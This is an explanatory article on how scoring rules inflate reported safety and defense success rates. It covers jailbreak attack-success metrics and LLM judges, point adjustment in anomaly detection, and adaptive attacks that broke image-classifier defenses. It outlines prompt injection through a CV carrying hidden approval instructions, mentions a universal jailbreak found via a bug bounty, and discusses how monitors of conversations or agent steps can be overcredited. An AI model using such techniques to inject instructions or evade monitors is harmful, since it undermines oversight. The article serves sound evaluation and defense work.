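# How scoring conventions inflate reported defense and safety success rates

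## What a reported success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that count as successful in a test of a system's safeguards. The defense success rate is one minus the ASR. AI companies publish these rates to show how well a model resists misuse, and researchers use them to rank attacks and defenses. Scoring conventions are the rules that turn raw test results into a rate: which attacks the testers ran, how many tries each goal got, who judged whether a try worked, how much harm counted as success, and which cases the testers left out. Two teams that follow different rules can report very different rates for the same system.

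Most recent work concerns large language models, programs that generate text in response to a written input called a prompt. Versions of the same difficulty also appear in anomaly detection, image recognition and privacy research.

### Attacks, defenses and judges

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies it as a direct prompting attack, meaning the attacker is the system's main user.

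In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. A language model has no firm boundary between the text it should obey and the text it should only process. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent such attacks completely, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" them.

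Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish six points at which a defense can act: training the model to refuse, screening the input, rewriting the input, intervening while the model generates, revising the output, and screening the output. They tested 15 defenses against 19 attacks and found that none was best everywhere.

A judge, either a person or an automated system, must then decide whether each attack worked. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so most studies automate the job. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early jailbreak studies searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. That method is cheap and repeatable, but a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Other studies used classifiers built to detect toxic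 language, which can miss a dangerous answer if it is polite. Most newer judges are language models that follow written instructions or a scoring rubric.

### The basic measures

Suppose testers try 1,000 harmful goals against a defended model, once each. An automated judge labels every response, and experts then carefully label the same responses. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge: attack succeeded | Judge: attack failed | Total |
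|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful response | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Experts: harmless response | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, by the judge | successes the judge counted / all goals | 160/1,000 = 16% |
| ASR, by the experts | real successes / all goals | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Defense success rate | one minus ASR | 84% by the judge, 80% by the experts |
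| Recall (true positive rate) | real successes the judge caught / all real successes | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | real failures the judge called successes / all real failures | 40/800 = 5% |
| Precision | real successes among those the judge counted | 120/160 = 75% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 67% |

Plain accuracy, the share of labels on which judge and experts agree, would be 88% here, but a judge that called every attack a failure would score 80%. Mu found the same problem in real data. Human annotators had marked 73 of 330 responses as successful jailbreaks, so calling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, agreed with the annotators 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were not successes.

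The meaning of "positive" depends on what is being tested. For a judge, it is a harmful response. For a filter that screens prompts, it is an attack, so a false positive is a harmless prompt that the filter blocks. *SafeBehavior* (2025), which proposes a jailbreak defense, defines its false positive rate this way, as the fraction of benign inputs that the system wrongly classifies as jailbreaks. Defense papers report a figure like this alongside the ASR because a system that refused every request would have a perfect defense success rate. *TERM* (2026), another defense paper, reports its defense success rate with an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that get no substantive answer.

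### A rate as an estimate of something

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft researchers, uses statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to explain what these percentages mean. It distinguishes an estimate, the number a study obtains, from an estimand, the real-world quantity that the number is supposed to approximate. An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate, but studies often compute it without saying what it estimates.

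Four things determine the estimand. The success criterion specifies exactly which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test's examples represent. The attacker's conditions are the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three together a probabilistic threat model. The fourth is the aggregation rule, which determines how the results of separate attempts combine into one verdict per goal.

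For a single attempt at each goal, the quantity of interest is

α = Pr[ s(response, goal) = 1 ], for a goal drawn at random from the distribution D,

where s is the ideal success criterion, the verdict that a perfect adjudicator would give. A test has access to neither s nor D. It has an imperfect judge J and a finite list of n prompts, and it computes

ASR = (number of goals for which J(response, goal) = 1) / n.

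The second expression approximates the first only so far as J tracks s and the list resembles D.

Aggregation is the easiest of the four to overlook, partly because "attack success rate" (ASR) sounds like a share of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the published figure is normally a share of goals, and a goal may get many attempts. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and words each request in two ways. The first wording succeeds on 30 goals and the second on 30 different ones. The ASR is 30% averaged over all 200 attempts, and also 30% for the best single wording. If a goal counts as achieved whenever either wording works, the ASR is 60%, and the defense success rate drops from 70% to 40% on the same responses.

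Luo and Han list several of these variants, which all appear in the literature under the same name. Even the more specific labels are unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" meant success by any attempt on a goal in one well-known study and the score of the single best prompt template in another. They also found that many papers define their ASR ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Readers then can't tell which quantity the figure estimates, and can seldom correct the figure without a log of individual attempts.

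### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain their conditions with a clinical trial. Of the patients on a new treatment, 65% are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. Concluding that the treatment would help other patients is an inference that requires statistics. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

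If the researchers had measured survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for standard care, patients on the new treatment would have had a year less in which to die. The comparison would be worthless even if the sample were enormous and the difference statistically significant, because the two percentages would estimate different things. The authors use the term conceptual coherence for having estimands that it makes sense to compare. Any competent trial would meet this requirement, but some jailbreak studies don't. In one case that the authors examine, an attack with a single attempt at each goal is compared with one that has 392 attempts per goal.

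Success rates are also hard to compare when the goals being tested differ. Papers often report that a model is more vulnerable in one area of risk than in another, say adult content against crime, but they use a separate list of prompts for each area, and nobody has calibrated the lists for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

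Their other condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its own estimand accurately. Judge errors can undermine it, because they push the rate up or down by an amount that depends on how often the judge misses harm and how often it flags harmless responses. The prompts can also undermine it. A large comparison of jailbreak methods reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten prompts against the policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

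Using the same procedure on both sides does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the benchmark used to score it, the new result is meaningless even though the test has not changed.

The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and the argument for them is mostly logical, so it does not depend much on the few jailbreak studies the paper analyzes. But the framework requires a distribution of attack goals, and nobody has a representative sample of what real attackers want. It also leaves open what should count as harm. A criterion can be exact but useless, as in the paper's example of defining bad behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Much adversarial testing doesn't need a rate, because one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

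### Inflation and its direction

A reported rate is inflated when it exceeds the quantity that the claim is about. For a defense:

inflation = reported defense success rate − the defense success rate that the claim concerns.

The gap has two parts. Measurement error is the difference between the reported number and the quantity the test was meant to estimate. The rest is the difference between that quantity and the one the claim is about. In the invented table above, the judge's figure is 84% and the experts' is 80%, so measurement error adds four points. Suppose attackers who could retry and adjust their wording would achieve half of the goals. Citing the 84% as evidence that the system withstands determined attackers would then inflate the success rate by 34 points, only four of which a perfect judge would remove.

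A success rate can be accurate for a narrow claim and badly inflated for a broad one, even if nobody has been dishonest. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and ran them against a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, with and without protective classifiers. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the model's own safety training.

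That 95% is a relative reduction, (86 − 4.4)/86, which is also how Luo and Han score defenses. The defense success rate on the same prompts is 95.6%. The two figures are close only because the unprotected model let through 86% of the prompts. If it had let through 10%, and the model with classifiers still let through 4.4%, the defense success rate would still be 95.6%, but the relative reduction would be 56%.

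Either figure fairly describes the results on those 10,000 prompts. However, Anthropic cared most about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work across many different requests, and outsiders found one in its bug bounty program. The 4.4% average does not apply to an attacker who has a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported the percentage and the break together, so the result is inflated only when someone repeats the percentage alone as a claim about attackers in general. NIST similarly cautions that current evaluations as a whole may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do.

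Scoring choices can bias the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction. A judge that misses harmful responses lowers the ASR, which makes the defense look better. Over-flagging raises the ASR and makes the attack look better, as does including prompts that were harmless to begin with. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 96.0% for one family of attacks with a judge that looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a stricter judge.

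Over-flagging by automated judges is better documented than missed harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses and found that, in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives. Its annotators saw only responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the study cannot show how often judges miss harm.

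*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge against two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones, so the published attack success rates are probably too low, as the paper warns. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. The standard definitions divide missed responses by the number of harmful ones and wrongly flagged responses by the number of harmless ones. The paper's precision of 94.4% implies roughly 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, which puts both error rates at about 13%.

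The same judge can also overstate one defense's success rate and understate another's. The judge in the invented table, with its recall of 60% and false positive rate of 5%, turned a true defense success rate of 80% into 84%. Suppose a much stronger defense lets through only 20 harmful responses in 1,000. The same judge would catch 12 of those 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, giving a defense success rate of 93.9% when the true rate is 98%. The real difference of 18 points between the two defenses would shrink to about 10.

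## Crediting a detector with a whole anomaly for one correct point

A scoring rule can inflate a success rate even when every label is correct. The best-documented case is in time-series anomaly detection, where a widely used rule gave random guesses higher scores than almost all published methods.

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a server's load every minute. An anomaly is one or more consecutive points that depart from the normal pattern, perhaps because a part has failed or someone has broken into the system. A detector gives each point an anomaly score and raises an alert wherever the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers test it on a recording in which people have marked the anomalous points. The simplest scoring method treats every point as a separate case, so recall is the share of anomalous points that the detector flags, and precision is the share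 of flagged points that are anomalous.

Scoring each point separately penalizes detectors heavily when anomalies are long. If each point covers one minute and a detector raises an alert only in the first minute of a ten-hour outage, its recall is 1 in 600, even though the engineer on duty now knows that something is wrong.

### The rule and its rationale

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018), Xu and colleagues tested a detector on business data from a large internet company. They argued that operators don't care about point-by-point scores and will accept an alert anywhere in a continuous anomaly "if the delay is not too long". So they counted every point of an anomaly as detected if the detector flagged any of them, and scored points outside the anomalies as before. Researchers later called this point adjustment.

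Their illustration has ten points, including two anomalies of three points each. The detector flags two points of one anomaly, none of the other, and two normal points. Before adjustment, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/6 and the F1 score is 0.40. Adjustment also counts the missed third point of the first anomaly as detected, which raises precision to 3/5, recall to 3/6 and F1 to 0.55.

Point adjustment does not include the condition about delay, so a detector gets the same credit for an alert in the last minute of an anomaly as for one in the first. Xu and colleagues reported the average delay separately.

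### Why random flags score well

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point independently with probability q. It misses an anomaly of L points only if it leaves all L of them unflagged, which has probability (1 − q)^L. Therefore

probability of hitting the anomaly = 1 − (1 − q)^L.

However small q is, this approaches 1 as L grows. After adjustment it is also the expected recall, R. If a share γ of all points is anomalous, the adjusted precision is approximately

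P = γR / (γR + (1 − γ)q).

In a series of 10,000 points with one 1,000-point anomaly, a detector that flags each point at random with 1% probability flags an average of 10 anomalous points and 90 normal ones. The probability that it flags at least one anomalous point is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
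| Before adjustment | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After adjustment | 1,000 | 90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Adjustment multiplies the number of correct flags by a hundred without changing the number of false ones. It can never lower a score, because it only turns misses into hits.

The adjusted score depends heavily on the length of the anomalies. If the same 1,000 anomalous points came as 100 anomalies of ten points each, the detector would have a 9.6% chance of hitting each one, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.16. Even the best choice of q would raise that only to about 0.5. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) observe in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, a survey of twenty evaluation metrics, that the anomalies in Xu and colleagues' own data were very short compared with those in some of the datasets to which later papers applied the rule. The rule therefore inflated scores less on Xu and colleagues'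 data than on some of the later datasets.

### Random scores against published detectors

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this on the five most widely used benchmark datasets. They gave each point a uniformly random anomaly score, averaged the results over five runs, and compared them with the results of seven published methods. They used the best figures in the literature for those methods, or their own reproductions where no figures existed.

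| Dataset | Random score, adjusted F1 | Best published method, adjusted F1 | Random score, plain F1 | Best published method, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (model water-treatment plant) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.81 |
| WADI (model city water network) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
| MSL (NASA spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (NASA spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
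| SMD (28 servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random numbers beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception, SMD, is consistent with the derivation by Kim and colleagues. Its anomalies average only 90 points, and they calculate that a random score can reach only about 0.8 under such conditions. Without the adjustment, the random detector's F1 scores are the same as those from flagging every point.

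On the two NASA datasets, MSL and SMAP, the published methods scored about 0.9 after adjustment, but without it they barely beat the random score on MSL and did only a little better on SMAP. Adjustment also greatly changed the ranking of methods. On SWaT, the rank correlation between adjusted and plain F1 was 0.07, though this is based on only a handful of methods.

Garg and colleagues (2021) had already found the same effect on seven datasets in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*. After adjustment, a random detector scored above 0.6 on all seven and outscored the best real algorithm in their study on three of them.

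Even without the adjustment, F1 alone does not show whether a detector is any good. Kim and colleagues also used the raw size of the input as the anomaly score, with no model. This gave a plain F1 of 0.781 on SWaT, better than four of the seven published methods. An untrained neural network did about as well. According to the paper's text, one method, GDN, beat both baselines on every dataset, but in the paper's table GDN scored 0.217 on MSL, below their 0.239 and 0.236. A no-skill baseline is therefore useful under any scoring rule. Before this paper, researchers had mostly compared new methods with one another.

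### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

The choice of threshold also raised the random scores in the table. Kim and colleagues gave every method the threshold that produced its best score on the test data, because that was common practice. Xu and colleagues had done the same, trying every possible threshold and reporting the highest F1. Operators of a real monitoring system can't do this, because the labels don't exist until someone marks the anomalies after they happen. Garg and colleagues describe the best-threshold score as an upper limit on performance and note that it is not applicable in practice.

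Under point adjustment, a random detector's score depends heavily on its threshold. In the worked example above, flagging 1% of points gives an adjusted F1 of 0.96, but flagging 25% gives 0.47, because the extra flags add false alarms without adding credit for the anomaly. A detector with no skill therefore scores best by flagging rarely, since a long anomaly is still likely to contain a flagged point. On WADI, Garg and colleagues' random detector got its 0.96 at a threshold that flagged only 0.17% of points.

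*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.453 for a random score on SWaT, less than half of Kim and colleagues' figure. A different threshold could explain the whole gap, since the formula above gives 0.45 for a random detector that flags a third of all points.

Fixing the threshold in advance is straightforward. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) picks each model's threshold on separate validation data, then applies it unchanged to the test data. Other approaches only partly solve the problem. In their main comparison, Garg and colleagues flag exactly as many points as the test set has anomalies, a number an operator would not know. They also try a threshold that needs no test labels, but they run it at five settings and report the best result.

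### What the operator's argument supports

Point adjustment is based on the sensible idea that one alert per incident is often enough. Scoring a detector on whether it flags every minute of an outage measures something few operators want.

According to Sørbø and Ruocco, the mistake is in how precision is computed. Suppose a detector raises two alerts, one inside a long anomaly and one outside. The operator investigates both and finds the anomaly, so a recall of 1 is fair. But half of the alerts were false, so the precision should be 0.5. Point adjustment counts the one correct alert as hundreds before computing precision, which brings it close to 1, and nothing in the operator's argument justifies that step.

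Garg and colleagues' composite F-score credits a detector for finding an anomaly without counting the points it missed as detected. Recall is the share of anomalies in which the detector flagged at least one point. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, with no adjustment. The score combines the two as F1 does. In the worked example, the random detector has a recall of 1, since it found the only anomaly, and a precision of 0.10, for a composite score of 0.18. On WADI, the random detector's score fell from 0.96 with point adjustment to 0.13 with the composite score. The best real algorithm, which had scored slightly below the random detector after adjustment, got 0.53.

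The composite score still has weaknesses. On the SKAB dataset, the random detector scored 0.54 and the best algorithm 0.56, mainly because so many of SKAB's points are anomalous that random flags are often right. The score's precision also counts points, whereas operators respond to alarms. A detector that flags 900 consecutive points of the long anomaly and ten isolated normal points has 99% precision, yet ten of its eleven alarms are false. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), an industrial benchmark, avoids this by counting each anomaly once, but it ignores how long the anomaly lasted.

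Researchers have not yet agreed on a score. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, listed nine properties that a good score should have, such as ranking a detector lower if it raises more false alarms and higher if it responds sooner. They checked 37 existing scores and found none that had all nine. They then proposed a new score that does, but this is weaker support for the score than it may seem, because they also chose the properties.

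### The replacements

Researchers have proposed many other substitutes for point adjustment. They differ mainly in what a detector must do to earn credit.

Kim and colleagues' PA%K credits a detector with the whole anomaly only if it has flagged more than K% of the anomaly's points. It is the same as ordinary point adjustment at K = 0 and plain F1 at K = 100. They suggest averaging F1 over all values of K, which on SWaT gave 0.88 for a trained model and 0.41 for random scores. Random detectors lose most of their advantage, but a detector can still pass a low K by flagging many points. In the worked example, flagging 25% of points at random passes K = 20 and yields an F1 of 0.47.

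Ren and colleagues (2019) added a time limit in *Time-Series Anomaly Detection Service at Microsoft*. A detector gets credit for an anomaly only if it raises an alert within seven points of the start for data recorded every minute, three for hourly data and one for daily data. This restores the condition that Xu and colleagues had stated but left out of their rule, and it came three years before Kim and colleagues' critique. A random detector that flags 1% of points has only an 8% chance of meeting the seven-point limit, but if it does, it still gets the full inflated credit.

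Gim and Min, who worked on monitoring systems at the Korean company Kakao, object that PA%K penalizes early detection, which operators want most. In one of their examples, a detector flags an anomaly as soon as it starts, then stops flagging it. Its F1 is 0.933 under point adjustment but 0.222 under PA%K with K = 20. Another detector starts late but flags more points, and it gets 0.933 under both rules. Their alternative reduces the credit with each step of delay, which ranks the early detector above the late one. In their own results on SMAP and SWaT, however, a random score still beat all three published detectors under this rule.

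*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul et al., 2018) compares predicted and real anomalies as ranges of time. Recall can include a reward for overlapping an anomaly at all, as well as one for how much of it the prediction covers. Precision has no reward for overlap alone, because "existence by itself is too low a bar". Users can adjust the weights and functions, so two papers that report a range-based F1 may have computed it differently.

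*Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022) assigns each flagged point to the nearest anomaly, measures the distance between them, and converts that distance into the probability that a randomly placed point would have been farther away. These affiliation scores give credit for near misses, which helps when the labels are imprecise. But they also give a random detector a high baseline. Its precision is about 0.5 because its flags are about as close to the anomalies as random points are. If it flags many points, every anomaly will have a flag nearby, so its recall is near 1 and its F1 is about two-thirds.

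**All thresholds at once.** Some scores avoid choosing a threshold by measuring the area under a curve that runs through all of them. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall. The volume-under-the-surface scores, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR, also add a buffer of partial credit on either side of each anomaly and average over different buffer widths. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer raises the score expected by chance. It proposes a correction long familiar from cluster analysis:

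adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (perfect score − expected random score).

A random detector then averages zero, whatever the buffer.

The worked example shows how much the scoring convention changes the score of a single detector, which flags 1% of 10,000 points at random. The data contain one anomaly of 1,000 points.

| Scoring rule | F1 of the random detector |
|---|---|
| Point by point | 0.02 |
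| Point adjustment | 0.96 |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 0.02 |
| Seven-point time limit | 0.96 in about 8% of runs, otherwise 0 |
| Composite F-score | 0.18 |

### Reporting the best of several runs

Most of the evidence that these replacements work came from the people who proposed them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than twenty scores and found that some were up to ten times better than others at separating real detectors from random ones. Point adjustment was among those that did poorly. Lyu (July 2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, asked whether detectors with no skill could match real ones under the new rules.

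Lyu tested 12 metrics, with point adjustment as a control, on 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each series contains one anomaly, typically about 100 points long and 0.34% of the series. For every series, Lyu ran six real detectors and compared the best score with those from up to 41 runs of detectors that had no information about the anomaly's location. These no-skill detectors produced outputs such as noise, a random walk (a line that drifts up and down by chance) or a single spike in a random place. A metric failed on a series if a no-skill run reached 90% of the best real score, and Lyu called the metric "gameable" if it failed on at least a quarter of the series.

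| Metric | Series failed, one run | Best of 10 runs | Best of 41 runs | Runs needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| Range-AUC-ROC | 5% | 27% | 64% | 9 |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | never |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | never |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | never |

With a single random run, none of the replacements was gameable on this archive or on five other benchmarks. But if someone runs a detector several times with different random seeds and reports only the best result, affiliation F1 becomes gameable at three runs and the ROC scores at nine to eleven. At 41 runs, affiliation F1 did worse than point adjustment, which failed on about 76% of series.

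The arithmetic resembles that of the random flags. If one run clears the bar with probability p, the best of N independent runs clears it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For affiliation F1, p = 0.11 and N = 3 gives 30%, close to what Lyu found. For VUS-PR, the formula predicts a failure rate of 56% at 41 runs, far above the actual 8%. The formula assumes that every series is equally vulnerable, which is false for the precision-recall scores. Their few failures occurred on series where the real detectors also scored near zero, and more random runs had little effect on the other series.

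When anomalies are rare, a random score can do well on ROC but poorly on precision-recall. Suppose 100 of 30,000 points are anomalous, and a random walk used as the anomaly score happens to be fairly high during the anomaly, so that the anomalous points rank just inside the top 10%. They outrank 90% of normal points, so the area under the ROC curve is about 0.9. That looks excellent, but it is not hard to get with ten or so tries. To catch the anomaly at that threshold, an operator would have to investigate 3,000 points to find 100, a precision of about 3%. Precision-recall scores stay low because rare anomalies keep precision low, and a lucky ranking cannot change that much. In a direct comparison at 41 runs, VUS-ROC failed on 131 series where VUS-PR did not, and the reverse never happened.

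Kim and colleagues had recommended reporting the area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve to reduce the dependence on thresholds. Lyu instead recommends reporting a ROC area only alongside a precision-recall score.

Even the precision-recall scores did not hold up on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), where VUS-PR reached the 25% line at 41 runs and range-based F1 reached 35%. NAB's creators labeled about 10% of the data as anomalous by drawing a window around the start of each event, so random flags are right far more often there than in the UCR archive. That probably contributes, but it can't fully explain the result, since failure rates on the other benchmarks don't rise steadily with the share of anomalous points. The strength of the real detectors also matters. On SMD, where they scored highest, there was little inflation under most metrics even at 41 runs.

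Lyu's study is limited in that it is one researcher's work, its six real detectors do not include the best published systems, and some of the additional benchmarks have only 22 to 52 series. It also tests noise, and a detector designed to exploit a particular metric might do better. Huet and colleagues had shown that such a detector could reach high precision and recall under the range-based scores, which noise barely affected. Lyu calls picking the best seed endemic in machine learning, but the experiment measures how the practice would affect a score, not how many papers do it.

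### Conversations caught by a single flag

These studies cover sensors, servers and spacecraft, not AI safety evaluations, and there is little evidence on whether published safety evaluations use the same credit rule. The same mistake is possible there, because a monitor that reads a long conversation turn by turn, or an AI agent's work step by step, also produces a series of flags. An evaluator could count the whole conversation or task as caught after one flag.

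Suppose a monitor flags 2% of turns at random and every conversation has 50 turns. It will flag at least one turn in 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, of harmful conversations. If the evaluator counts catches by conversation and false alarms by turn, the monitor appears to catch 64% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2%. If it flagged 5% of turns, it would appear to catch 92%.

Counting by conversation is legitimate if one flag is enough to stop the conversation or bring in a reviewer. But harmless conversations then have to be counted the same way, and the random monitor would flag 64% of those too, showing that it can't tell the two apart. The timing of the flag also needs checking. If the model gave its harmful answer at turn 10 and the monitor first raised a flag at turn 45, counting the conversation as caught ignores the delay, as Xu and colleagues' rule does.

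## Testing image-classifier defenses with attacks built to break them

Even with a sound scoring rule, a defense's success rate depends on which attacks the testers run. The longest record of this comes from research on image classifiers. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies co-authored by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini re-tested 32 published defenses and detectors with attacks tailored to each one. Most added little or no protection.

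### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "truck", to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually by changes too small for a person to notice. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if

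D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′.

D measures distance, and epsilon (ε) is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common measure, ℓ∞, is the biggest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8, about 3% of the range. Other measures are ℓ2, the overall size of the change, and ℓ0, the number of pixels changed.

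Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may make any change within ε. It resembles a defense success rate, but it also counts images the classifier mislabels without any attack as failures. If a model labels 90% of images correctly and an attacker can cause it to mislabel half of those, its robust accuracy is 45%.

Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. At ε = 8/255, each value has up to 17 options, so the picture has as many as 17^3072 variants. Random sampling doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

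Testers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images on which it fails. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. Hence

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack.

Running several attacks tightens this bound if the tester counts an image as defended only when every attack on it fails. Different attacks may succeed on different images, just as the two wordings of each request in the earlier example may succeed on different requests.

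### How an attack can fail on a weak model

Most strong attacks use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attack changes the picture in the direction that increases the error, trims the change to stay within ε, and repeats. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works only if following the gradient leads toward adversarial examples, and a defense can make the gradient useless for finding them without removing any.

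*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. A defense may round off the input, so that tiny changes have no effect and the gradient is zero or undefined. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is misleading on the next. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

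A model's measured robustness can change even when its decisions do not. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every decision, and therefore the true robust accuracy, unchanged. But the gradient of the usual error measure can then become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. An attack using the usual error measure left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its 81.3% on unaltered images. A combination of four attacks left 40.2%. The model's developers had avoided this problem in their own evaluation and reported 43.2%.

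### The re-tests of 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, which are meant to flag adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. One detector for CIFAR-10 caught 99% of the examples produced by simple, fast attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. They then designed an attack to fool the classifier and the detector together, and it defeated the detector completely. The changes to the images had to be 34% larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

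Another detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 96% of examples from simple attacks with under 1% false positives, and 75% from the stronger attack. It still caught 60% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. After they worked out why the attack was failing and changed its objective, 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported an adaptive test that still overstated the defense. This detector forced the attacker to make much larger changes to the pictures, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.

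Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the model, though one had proposed its detector as an analysis tool and not as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Four of the results were:

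| Defense | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | 46% | 9% |

Some developers had considered a stronger test and dismissed it. The team that proposed random resizing wrote that an attack covering more of the random choices would be computationally impossible, but roughly the same attack reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

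The exceptions were two forms of adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. The better one scored 47% in the re-test, which did not contradict its developers' claims. The first defense in the table combined adversarial training with its own encoding and scored 30%, worse than adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained it against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger attacks.

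By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defenses, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got around all of them.

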